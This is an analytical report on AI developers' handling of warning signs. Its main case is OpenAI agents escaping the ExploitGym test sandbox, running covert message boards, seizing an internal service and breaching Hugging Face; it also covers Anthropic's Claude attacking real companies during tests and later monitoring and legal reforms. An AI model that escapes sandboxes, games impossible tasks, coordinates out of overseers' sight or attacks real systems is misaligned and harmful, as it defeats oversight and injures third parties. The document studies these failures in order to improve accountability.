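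Many of the tasks were impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, cites the test designers' estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They bypassed limits on their network access and used an internal service, meant only for supplying software packages, as a message board. Between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

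OpenAI said in a technical report on 26 August that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### The warnings in order

The table draws on the technical report and OpenAI's blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). "Not public" means that OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed the information, though someone in the company may have a record of it.

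| Date | What happened, and who saw it | Who else heard | What people decided | What anyone verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff; anyone more senior is not public | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Responders identified the source of the activity |
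| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over the software service | Leaders responsible for incident response | To open a security incident and take the service offline | Responders found unauthorised accounts and altered settings |
| 5–6 July | Engineers blocked the known route to administrator access and rebuilt the service | The software's maker | To bring the rebuilt service into use | Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed |
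| 7 July | Security tests resumed | Not public | To restart; who approved it is not public | Not public |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Apparently nobody | Nothing | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, whose staff detected and stopped them | The public, on 16 July, though not that OpenAI's agents were responsible | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
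| 19–21 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised another alert | Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | To stop ExploitGym and disclose OpenAI's part | The two companies compared stolen credentials |

### The team that saw it first

Someone noticed the problem in late May, but it is unclear what happened to the warning after that. OpenAI has not said which team noticed it, whether anyone there wrote it down, or whom they told.

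According to OpenAI, when the software service failed in July, the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Those leaders were in much the same position as the planner at the invented plant, who changed the alarm test without seeing the engineer's memo.

The message board began on 12 May, when an agent left a note asking for a missing file, and was about two weeks old when the team saw it. On 26 May other agents used Hugging Face users' credentials, which were publicly visible online, to write to Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI says that this happened in an unrelated project and that it has no evidence of a link to the July intrusion. An auditor should still include the 26 May incident, because a similar failure elsewhere can be a warning even if it didn't lead to the accident. Possibly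 nobody noticed it in May, in which case the process failed at the first stage.

If researchers had understood the late-May warning, they might have changed the model's training as well as the sandbox. The message board developed during training, when a model receives rewards for completing tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them. OpenAI later found that some agents had earned rewards by exploiting their surroundings, and that serious cases of unauthorised messaging had become more common over one of the training runs behind the experimental model. But one team's observation in May would not have revealed these patterns, which OpenAI found by searching old records for behaviour it already knew about.

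### The alert on 27 June

Staff investigated the second warning, and some of their findings are public. The monitoring tool had detected suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to agents using the message board and the software service to move around the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

That advice may have been reasonable. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so a tool that looks for hacking will probably raise alerts during it. If such alerts came every week and led to nothing, the staff had little reason to treat this one differently. An auditor should ask for a list of every alert that responders linked to a security test that year and what they did about each one. OpenAI has not published this information.

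On the other hand, these agents had got into the network around the test, when they were supposed to attack a target inside it. They had also gained administrator access to the software service the evening before and created two accounts for themselves. Responders seem not to have noticed this until 5 July, so a closer look on 27 June might have exposed the takeover eight days earlier.

The 27 June investigation also makes the leaders' ignorance harder to explain. OpenAI's blog post contrasts what the leaders knew on 5 July with what an internal team had seen in May, but the responders had learned about the message board only eight days before the leaders needed to know about it. Information was therefore lost within the security response itself, and the distance between researchers and security staff cannot be the whole explanation.

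Stopping that one run would not have prevented the intrusion, which grew out of tests that OpenAI launched from 7 July onward. The pause would have helped only if someone had used it to find out how agents were getting out and what they were telling each other.

### A fix and a restart

By late on 4 July, the agents were using the software service so heavily that it stopped working. This time the responders discovered the takeover. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and preserved the stored data. By the early hours of 6 July, engineers had brought a rebuilt version online, and that day OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw the agents had used.

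This response was fast, but it did not last. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the earliest runs that METR examined. By that evening, agents were exchanging messages again.

According to OpenAI, the agents had exploited a separate flaw that nobody knew about, so it would be unfair to blame the engineers for not blocking it. But the engineers were closing individual routes while the agents kept looking for new ones. NASA had a similar problem with falling foam after the loss of Columbia.

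The rebuild had also wiped the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect. The leaders could hardly have meant to stop the agents from messaging each other if they didn't know it was happening. If they had known, they might have asked whether agents could set up another board on the rebuilt service.

There is little public evidence of how OpenAI checked the repair. Its timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July but does not identify who or what made them. OpenAI also says it had "tested and validated this sandbox", without giving a date. A convincing test would have run a few agents on difficult tasks in the rebuilt environment while someone watched for attempts to escape. OpenAI instead launched tens of thousands of agents over the next few days. Its systems for monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour were not running on these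 tests.

### The impossible tasks

The repair also left the impossible tasks in place. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. But 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198, OpenAI found. For each task in this group, the rate of discussion was about 47 times as high as for each of the other 700:

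(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI worked out the 93 per cent figure only after the intrusion. Before then, its staff could have seen that no model solved these tasks, but that alone was a weak warning, because an unsolved task may simply be hard, and hard tasks are useful for measuring progress.

An earlier clue came on 8 May, when an agent in training had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it was not allowed to reach. It tried to get round the network limits and failed. Anyone who had studied that attempt might have asked how many other agents had impossible tasks and how those agents were responding. OpenAI has not said whether anyone did.

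### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it was worried about its own data and did not yet suspect its own agents.

The alert of 19 July concerned a later attack by the agents on OpenAI's internal systems, where a monitoring tool had picked up unusual activity. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. By then, twelve days had passed since the agents regained access to the internet.

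In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This fairly describes the 19 July alert, but the statement left out the late-May observation, the advice of 27 June and the takeover discovered on 5 July, so its readers had no reason to ask whether OpenAI had followed up earlier warnings. The omission doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide these events, since the investigation had only just begun. OpenAI described the message board at a security conference on 5 August and published the earlier decisions three weeks later.

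### What OpenAI has admitted

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post of the same day it wrote that they "should have". "Should have" comes close to conceding that the staff had not acted reasonably, which "could have" leaves open. Both sentences include the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight". OpenAI also acknowledges in the blog post that weaknesses in how it responded to early signs and escalated them contributed to the incident.

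Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". That is too sweeping for 5 July, when staff did a good deal. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* attributes a stronger claim to OpenAI than the company made. An earlier response might have prevented the intrusion, or it might only have closed one more route and left the agents to find another. The same article says that OpenAI "knew in late May" about the internet access. One team knew, but an auditor would have to establish whether anyone with the authority to stop the training also knew.

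### What the outside assessors examined

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, on three visits between late July and mid-August. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the contents of the main message board, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
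2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute?

None of these questions is about what OpenAI's staff did. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the events of May. The period includes the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, but the assessors' task did not include judging either decision. Their task also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

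Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period the assessment covered as 7 to 13 July. Those dates don't match the formal terms, but they are close to what the assessors covered in practice, because they saw only one transcript from before the rebuild on 6 July. In that transcript, the agent that OpenAI believes was the first to gain administrator access, on 26 June, describes finding a message board where other agents were helping one another. A responder who read the transcript on 5 July would have learned about the board, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone read it then.

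For the ten days between that transcript and the rebuild, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing. Since OpenAI preserved the old service's stored data, an auditor with wider access might be able to recover the messages from those days and check that assurance.

The assessors took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They needed it because the transcripts were too long for three people to read, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where the text points this out. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by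 its findings.

METR considers the investigation an excellent precedent. A reader commenting on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called its terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted a neutral investigator to have access like the NTSB's. The disagreement is partly about what the investigation was for. The assessors learned a great deal about how the agents behaved, and the terms were adequate for studying that, but the terms were unsuitable for auditing whether earlier warnings were followed up.

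The security company CrowdStrike also helped OpenAI check its findings. CrowdStrike was working as an expert for OpenAI's outside lawyers, so OpenAI may be able to claim legal privilege over some of the work. RoSPA warns that this can happen with internal investigations.

### The employees' emails

In September 2026, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in the *New York Times* (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*) that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the intrusion. The employees were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

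A longer version of the article, DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, reports that executives responded by telling the two employees that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI added no further security protocols.

The newspaper saw messages, which are good evidence that the warning existed. The claim that nothing followed depends on the employees' word, and an executive could have ordered a change that they never heard about. OpenAI later conceded that its reasoning monitors were not running on the July tests, which supports the substance of the employees' concern, although the emails may have been about other tests.

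OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and recognised "a need to move faster" in improving its security.

The executives' reported reason had some merit. OpenAI uses these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, so delaying them could delay the safeguards too. But a release date doesn't affect whether unmonitored agents are dangerous. The FAA's reason for refusing to mark hotspots near Reagan National was likewise unrelated to the danger. The executives could have kept to the schedule and added monitoring, unless monitoring would have slowed the tests down. An auditor would need to know whether anyone estimated that delay.

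She would also need to know who had the authority to decide. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many day-to-day security decisions. She should therefore interview both, whether or not they received the emails.

### Older concerns about security

OpenAI employees raised security concerns internally before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (4 November 2026). UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, which appears to summarise the same reporting, cites five sources who said staff had warned managers and the board that employees with access to the source code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Staff feared that outsiders, including foreign governments,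 could get hold of sensitive information.

OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. It also said the main store does not contain model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

These warnings should not count as precursors of the Hugging Face intrusion. They were about people stealing OpenAI's secrets, not agents escaping from tests, and better control over who could read the source code would probably not have stopped the agents from escaping. Outside researchers also complained to the *New York Times* that OpenAI had initially disregarded flaws they reported, some of which exposed staff messages, but these complaints should not count as precursors either. Pusateri said that the company acted on such reports immediately.

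Together, these accounts could still indicate a general habit of putting speed ahead of security, as the Baker Panel's findings did for BP's refineries. But journalists look for people with complaints, and an employee whose warning led to a prompt repair has little reason to call a newspaper. An auditor would have to randomly sample OpenAI's internal security reports to find out how typical these cases were.

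### Which verdicts does the public record support?

| Warning | Verdict | Evidence that could settle or change it |
|---|---|---|
| The late-May observation | Undetermined, but probably never assessed | A written analysis by the team, or a message to someone who could stop the training |
| The 27 June alert | Undetermined | The responders' notes, with the reasons for their advice and the name of whoever accepted it |
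| The takeover discovered on 5 July | Action done but inadequate | Nothing is likely to change the verdict, but a record of tests before the restart could make the decision look more reasonable |
| The two employees' emails | Undetermined; never assessed, if the employees' account is complete | The full exchange, and any risk assessment or order that followed |

The firmest conclusion is that the July repair left the danger largely unchanged, because agents got out again within a day of the restart. That conclusion would hold even if the agents had never attacked Hugging Face.

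The best evidence about the late May warnings is OpenAI's statement that people did not yet understand the broader implications of the message board and the internet access. That is consistent with the warnings never having been assessed, but the team may have done some analysis that never reached the leaders, in which case the failure was in passing it on.

The 27 June alert is the hardest to classify. To count as "risk accepted with reasons", it needs both stated reasons and someone with the authority to accept the risk, and neither is public. The staff may have written a careful note explaining why the run could continue, or they may have seen that the activity came from a hacking test and looked no further. OpenAI's one-sentence account is consistent with both. Any notes probably still exist, since Axios reports that several state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve its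 documents.

There is no public evidence that anyone deliberately concealed a warning. There is also not enough public evidence to say that any particular person was negligent, because OpenAI has not published who knew what and when.

### The promised review

OpenAI said in its technical report that it was separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing. That review could answer many of these questions, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any results by early November 2026, ten weeks after the report.

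OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It also says responders to the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company plans clearer rules on who must be told about a problem, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The technical report lists these plans under "Changes made", but describes the rules for when to escalate a problem as still in development. An auditor should therefore record the plans as promises rather than completed changes.

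If the new 30-minute rule had applied to the 27 June alert, the responders would have had to pause the activity, because they had established that it was real. That would have reversed the advice given that day. But OpenAI describes the rule as part of its system for monitoring models' reasoning, and the alert came from a cybersecurity tool, so it is unclear whether the same alert would stop a run today.

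## What have AI developers found by searching their own records?

OpenAI's first public statement about the Hugging Face intrusion, on 21 July 2026, prompted its competitor Anthropic to begin a look-back two days later. A look-back is a search of old records for events that people missed or misjudged when they happened. Anthropic searched records from tests of how well its Claude models could break into computer systems. Each test run is a single session in which a model gets a task in a controlled environment that logs its actions (Fortune, 2026). *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs showed that Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

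### Anthropic's three breaches

In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that provided the test environments.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real | Result |
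|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name | Its written reasoning eventually recognised a real system in all four runs, but it carried on | It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, a public library of Python software | It considered that this might be a real attack, then concluded that it was in a simulation | The package ran on 15 real systems, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company |
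| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped | It had already compromised the application |

The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the machines were online. Anthropic reached two of the three victims before publishing its findings, and neither had detected the attack.

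In this case there was no closed warning to reopen, because the process had failed at the first stage. But anyone who read the Opus 4.7 transcripts would have found the model reasoning that its target was real. Anthropic accepts that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the tests in real time would have helped.

Staff stopped all cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the search began, and identified all three incidents the next day. Anthropic describes the review as proactive, which is fair in the sense that no victim had complained, but an accident at another company prompted it.

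### How complete was the search?

Nobody could have read 141,006 transcripts in two days, so software presumably did most of the searching. Anthropic hasn't explained its method, and the completeness of the result depends on it.

An auditor would first ask how Anthropic chose which runs to review. Anthropic says it reviewed those in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", but the incidents happened because people were wrong about which machines were online. A list of runs based on network records would be much more reliable than one based on what staff believed about the settings.

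The count also covers only break-ins. Anthropic gives no figure for near misses, meaning any other runs in which Claude reached the internet but did no damage. That figure could show whether the three incidents were rare accidents or the worst examples of something common.

Checking a random sample of the remaining transcripts could not rule out further incidents. The three known incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. If nobody had known about them, a random sample of 3,000 runs would have had only about a 12 per cent chance of including any of the six. If a careful reader found no incidents in 3,000 of the other transcripts, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of runs involving one would still be about 0.1 per cent, or 141 runs.

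Records from a separate source would be a better check. Irregular was conducting its own investigation, and an auditor could compare Irregular's list with Anthropic's. PyPI also had evidence, because its security systems had automatically removed Claude's package after about an hour.

When Anthropic published its findings, it was discussing an outside review with METR. METR would have access to all the transcripts, so it could check whether the findings were complete if the review's terms included that question. About a month later, Anthropic still described the review as planned.

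In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. Either the run was among the 141,006 searched in July and the search missed it, or the search was too narrow to include it, or the incident happened after the search. An auditor should establish which is true before relying on the July total.

### What OpenAI found later

OpenAI also found more victims of its agents as it searched. Its statement of 21 July concerned Hugging Face. By late August, Axios reported, OpenAI had found that the agents had also accessed systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, and a user's account at another service that it did not name.

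The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* records that outside researchers at Parse published a technical reconstruction of the attack on 25 September. The database's timeline includes nearly a million shortened web links that the agents created for the attack, and an attempt to use another AI model to get past a test meant to block bots. OpenAI replied that Parse's findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating.

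That is mildly reassuring, since the outside researchers apparently did not find a separate attack. But "consistent with" does not mean OpenAI had already found every item. If OpenAI had given its own list to a neutral party before Parse published, someone could have compared the two lists and estimated how much both had missed.

In September OpenAI disclosed six incidents, along with deadlines for reporting. Deadlines can shorten the time between discovering an incident and reporting it, but not the time before discovery. The deadline for Tesla's crash reports had the same limitation.

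The AI Incident Database also has a September entry about OpenAI's agents reportedly posting ChatGPT users' images to outside hosts in 53 instances. Like Anthropic's three breaches, these are only the cases somebody found, so there may have been more.

OpenAI was also late to discover that in June an agent had opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This happened before the Hugging Face intrusion, so a follow-up auditor would want to know how the agent got in. The event was a precursor if the agent used the same escape route as the July agents, but a separate failure if it was doing an ordinary task with permitted internet access. The auditor should also ask whether the portal's operator had noticed anything, since the operator's access logs would not depend on OpenAI's search.

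Meta and Google have also disclosed intrusions during tests. These count as look-backs only if the companies found them by searching old records, rather than through an alert at the time or a complaint from a victim.

### Replaying July with new monitors

A company can also use old records for a replay test, in which staff run the recorded activity from a past incident through new safeguards to see whether they would have caught it. OpenAI did this with the July activity and published the result on 29 October. According to Business Today, the new system in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

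This is better evidence than a statement that monitoring has improved, because the monitors had to recognise real, messy behaviour and did so early. In the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company says it believes the warning would have given responders time to interrupt the agents well before they could access external services.

The published times suggest a longer gap than OpenAI's "more than 30 hours" implies. Agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, so an alert 30 minutes later would have come about 71 hours before the start of 11 July, the earliest date usually given for the breach. The figure is still true, but OpenAI may have been counting from a later escape or to an earlier stage of the attack, since the agents had begun creating links for it on 9 July. The test was OpenAI's own reconstruction, and nobody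 appears to have published an independent validation.

#### Were the monitors switched on?

A replay result applies only when the safeguards are running, and in July they were not. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, and had not applied it to every run that used tools. The July tests were among the runs it did not monitor. Even a perfect replay result would have made no difference in July unless someone had also extended the monitoring.

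OpenAI says it has now done so. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced public model, the system covers every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks). An auditor could check this by comparing a list of all such runs with a list of those the monitors examined.

#### How many false alarms?

The result means little without the number of alerts the same system raises about harmless activity, because a monitor that raised an alert about every run would also have caught the July agents within 30 minutes.

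Anthropic's figures show how much this matters. Suppose that a monitor had examined its 141,006 runs, caught all six bad ones and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the others. It would have raised 147 alerts:

6 ÷ 147 ≈ 4 per cent

Only one alert in about 25 would have been real, and busy staff might soon have started dismissing them.

OpenAI's system tries to deal with this in stages. The first layer uses probes, which take little compute, to look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible, which also produces more false alarms. A second model then reviews what the agent wrote and did, and further AI investigators examine the most serious cases before the system alerts a person. Because of these later checks, a high rate of false alarms in the first layer need not overwhelm the staff. The number that reach people matters more,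 and to measure it OpenAI would have to replay ordinary weeks as well as the incident.

#### Would they catch something different?

OpenAI improved its monitoring after the intrusion, when it already knew what the agents had done. Passing a test on that intrusion is therefore easier than catching a new kind of misbehaviour.

The company recognises part of this problem. Because it is still working out whether the probes can detect unfamiliar misbehaviour, it also sends a random 5 per cent of the activity they did not flag to the next layer. This is a sensible way to look for missed cases, but it works better for common failures than for rare ones. If the probes miss 20 cases, the chance that the random check includes at least one is:

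1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

If they miss only one, the chance is 5 per cent. The reviewing model also has to recognise the problem when it sees it.

Anthropic's incidents would be a useful further test of OpenAI's layered review, because Claude did not have to break out of anything. It had been told that everything around it was a simulation, and it attacked real companies through an open connection. OpenAI's second layer reviews an agent's behaviour with the same context the agent had, so a reviewer that reads the same false statement about internet access could make the same mistake. A later layer compares the transcript with network records and could expose the error, but only if the case reaches that layer.

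OpenAI had previously tested another monitor, for models working on long tasks, by replaying a small set of environments in which a model had misbehaved. Testing on several incidents is better than testing on one, and it would be better still to test on incidents that the monitor's designers hadn't seen.

#### Would people have acted?

A recording ends with an alert, but in a real incident someone then has to decide what to do about it. Thirty hours would have been plenty of time if responders had reacted to an alert on 8 July as they did on 19 July, when they began stopping the runs within six hours. But on 27 June they let the run continue, and if they had done the same on 8 July, the agents might have gone on to attack Hugging Face anyway.

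A real incident in September provides better evidence about OpenAI's response. During training, a model used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates web addresses, to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune.

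The staff did not know that this alert would be important, so it tested their judgement in a way that the replay could not. But it was one case, two months after a notorious accident, when everybody had reason to be vigilant. The model had also reached the internet before the monitors caught it. To find out whether staff keep responding this way, OpenAI could occasionally insert recorded incidents into the live alerts without telling them.

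### A warning about a user

OpenAI has also tested new rules on an earlier warning about a person. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police.

Before the shooting, an automated system flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account and people reviewed it. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* adds that some urged the company to do so. OpenAI decided that the conversations did not show the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required for a police referral.

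On that evidence, the decision not to call the police most closely fits the verdict "risk accepted with reasons", though an auditor would need the reviewers' notes to confirm this. The employees' debate also weakens any claim that the danger was visible only in hindsight.

The ban was inadequate because the attacker opened a second account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter of 26 February that the company had a system for finding banned users who returned. OpenAI discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then told the police.

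#### The revised criteria

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for referrals more flexible because a user planning violence may not discuss the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. She said the company would refer the June 2025 account under the revised criteria if it discovered the account today.

This is in effect another replay test, with the same weakness. It shows that the new criteria fit the known case, but not how many harmless people would also be reported to the police under them. Suppose that OpenAI had 5,000 old cases of this kind on file. The attacker could be among the matches whether the criteria picked out 20 cases or 2,000, but in the second case far more people would be reported.

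O'Leary said that experts had begun helping to refine the criteria "several months ago", which would mean the work started before the shooting. If the new criteria were in force by early February, OpenAI could have applied them to its old bans and found this one before the attack. Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the attack, especially as police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. But the change in the criteria was a good reason to review the old decisions.

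#### Did OpenAI re-examine other cases?

O'Leary's letter promised better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the automated thresholds, but did not mention old cases. Soon afterwards, Canada's minister responsible for AI, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, as Osman (2026) reported on 5 March in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. According to CKOM, Solomon said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to review previously flagged cases and promptly report any missed ones to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

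OpenAI does not appear to have published a result by early November. It may have done the review and told only the police. That would be reasonable for the details of individual cases, but OpenAI could still publish totals.

OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, so it is unclear whether any of the referrals came from old cases. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that there was also no earlier figure to compare it with. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027. They would be more useful if they separated new cases from old ones and gave the number of old cases that staff had re-examined.

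Canada has arranged a limited outside check. In April, Solomon said the country's AI Safety Institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report (CityNews, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). The institute can use the protocols to judge whether the new criteria are sensible. To check whether OpenAI applied those criteria to every old case, it would also need the list of flagged accounts and a sample of the conversations.

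The conversations matter because the company's summary may leave out something important. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) says that in September a journalist who had revealed some of the attacker's exchanges reported that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. An auditor would need to know whether those exchanges were in the file that staff reviewed in June 2025 or came from the second account. The reviewers could not have seen exchanges from the second account, but if the exchanges were in the file, they may have overlooked a fault in the product as well as a dangerous user.

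Altman apologised to the community in April for not alerting the police. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that it had failed to warn the police and had not delivered the reforms it promised. OpenAI could answer part of the second allegation by publishing how many old cases it reopened and how many it referred.

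## Who could require such an audit of an AI developer?

No American state law yet requires an AI developer, after an accident, to let an outsider audit how it handled earlier warnings. Such a law would have to make the developer record near misses, because the events that give the most useful warnings often do no harm at the time, and keep those records. It would have to open the records to an outsider independent enough to report whatever they show. It would also have to let the public see whether the developer completed its corrective actions.

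### What the states have enacted

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, the most capable and expensive AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to CalMatters (2025), it requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, protects employees who report dangers, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The legal site CounselStack reproduces the law's section on incident reports.

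The other two laws are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. Both put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Illinois law is the first in the United States to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

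| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, on the same test |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
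| Duty to record near misses | None | None | None |
| Duty to keep transcripts and alerts | None | None | None, though the developer must keep the audit report |
| Outsider's access to records | No audit required | No audit required | Everything "reasonably necessary" for the yearly audit |
| Auditor's independence | No audit required | No audit required | No financial interest on either side, and no payment that depends on the result |
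| Published status of corrective actions | None | None | None, though the developer must publish a redacted audit report |

### Why near misses are left out

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk does harm. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
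- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

The Hugging Face intrusion caused no known injuries and no known damage on that scale, so probably only the last category could apply. The Next Web reports that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. They were taking a test meant to measure hacking rather than provoke deception, so the exception for tests might not protect OpenAI. But its lawyers could argue that evading an automated check is not deception, or that the episode did not show a greater risk of catastrophe.

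If even the intrusion is a borderline case, the late-May observation and the 27 June alert would almost certainly have fallen outside the definition. An auditor would most want records of those two events.

Even a reportable incident gives an auditor little to use. The developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, but need not list earlier warnings. All three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws, so an outsider cannot use those laws to find out whether OpenAI reported the July intrusion to California. Each state will publish yearly totals with the names removed. California's first totals are due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's are due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that.

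Existing laws in New York and Illinois could be used to cover near misses, because they require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer promised in its framework to log every escape from a test environment, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time it broke that promise and up to $3 million after that. But the developer writes the framework, and a cautious legal department would probably leave the promise out.

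The other power belongs to the office within New York's financial regulator that will administer the state's law. The office may consider requiring further reports, including "post-critical safety incident information". It could use this power to ask what warnings came before an incident and what happened to each one. The wording suggests that a critical safety incident would still have to happen first, though the list of examples is not exhaustive.

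### Models that never leave the company

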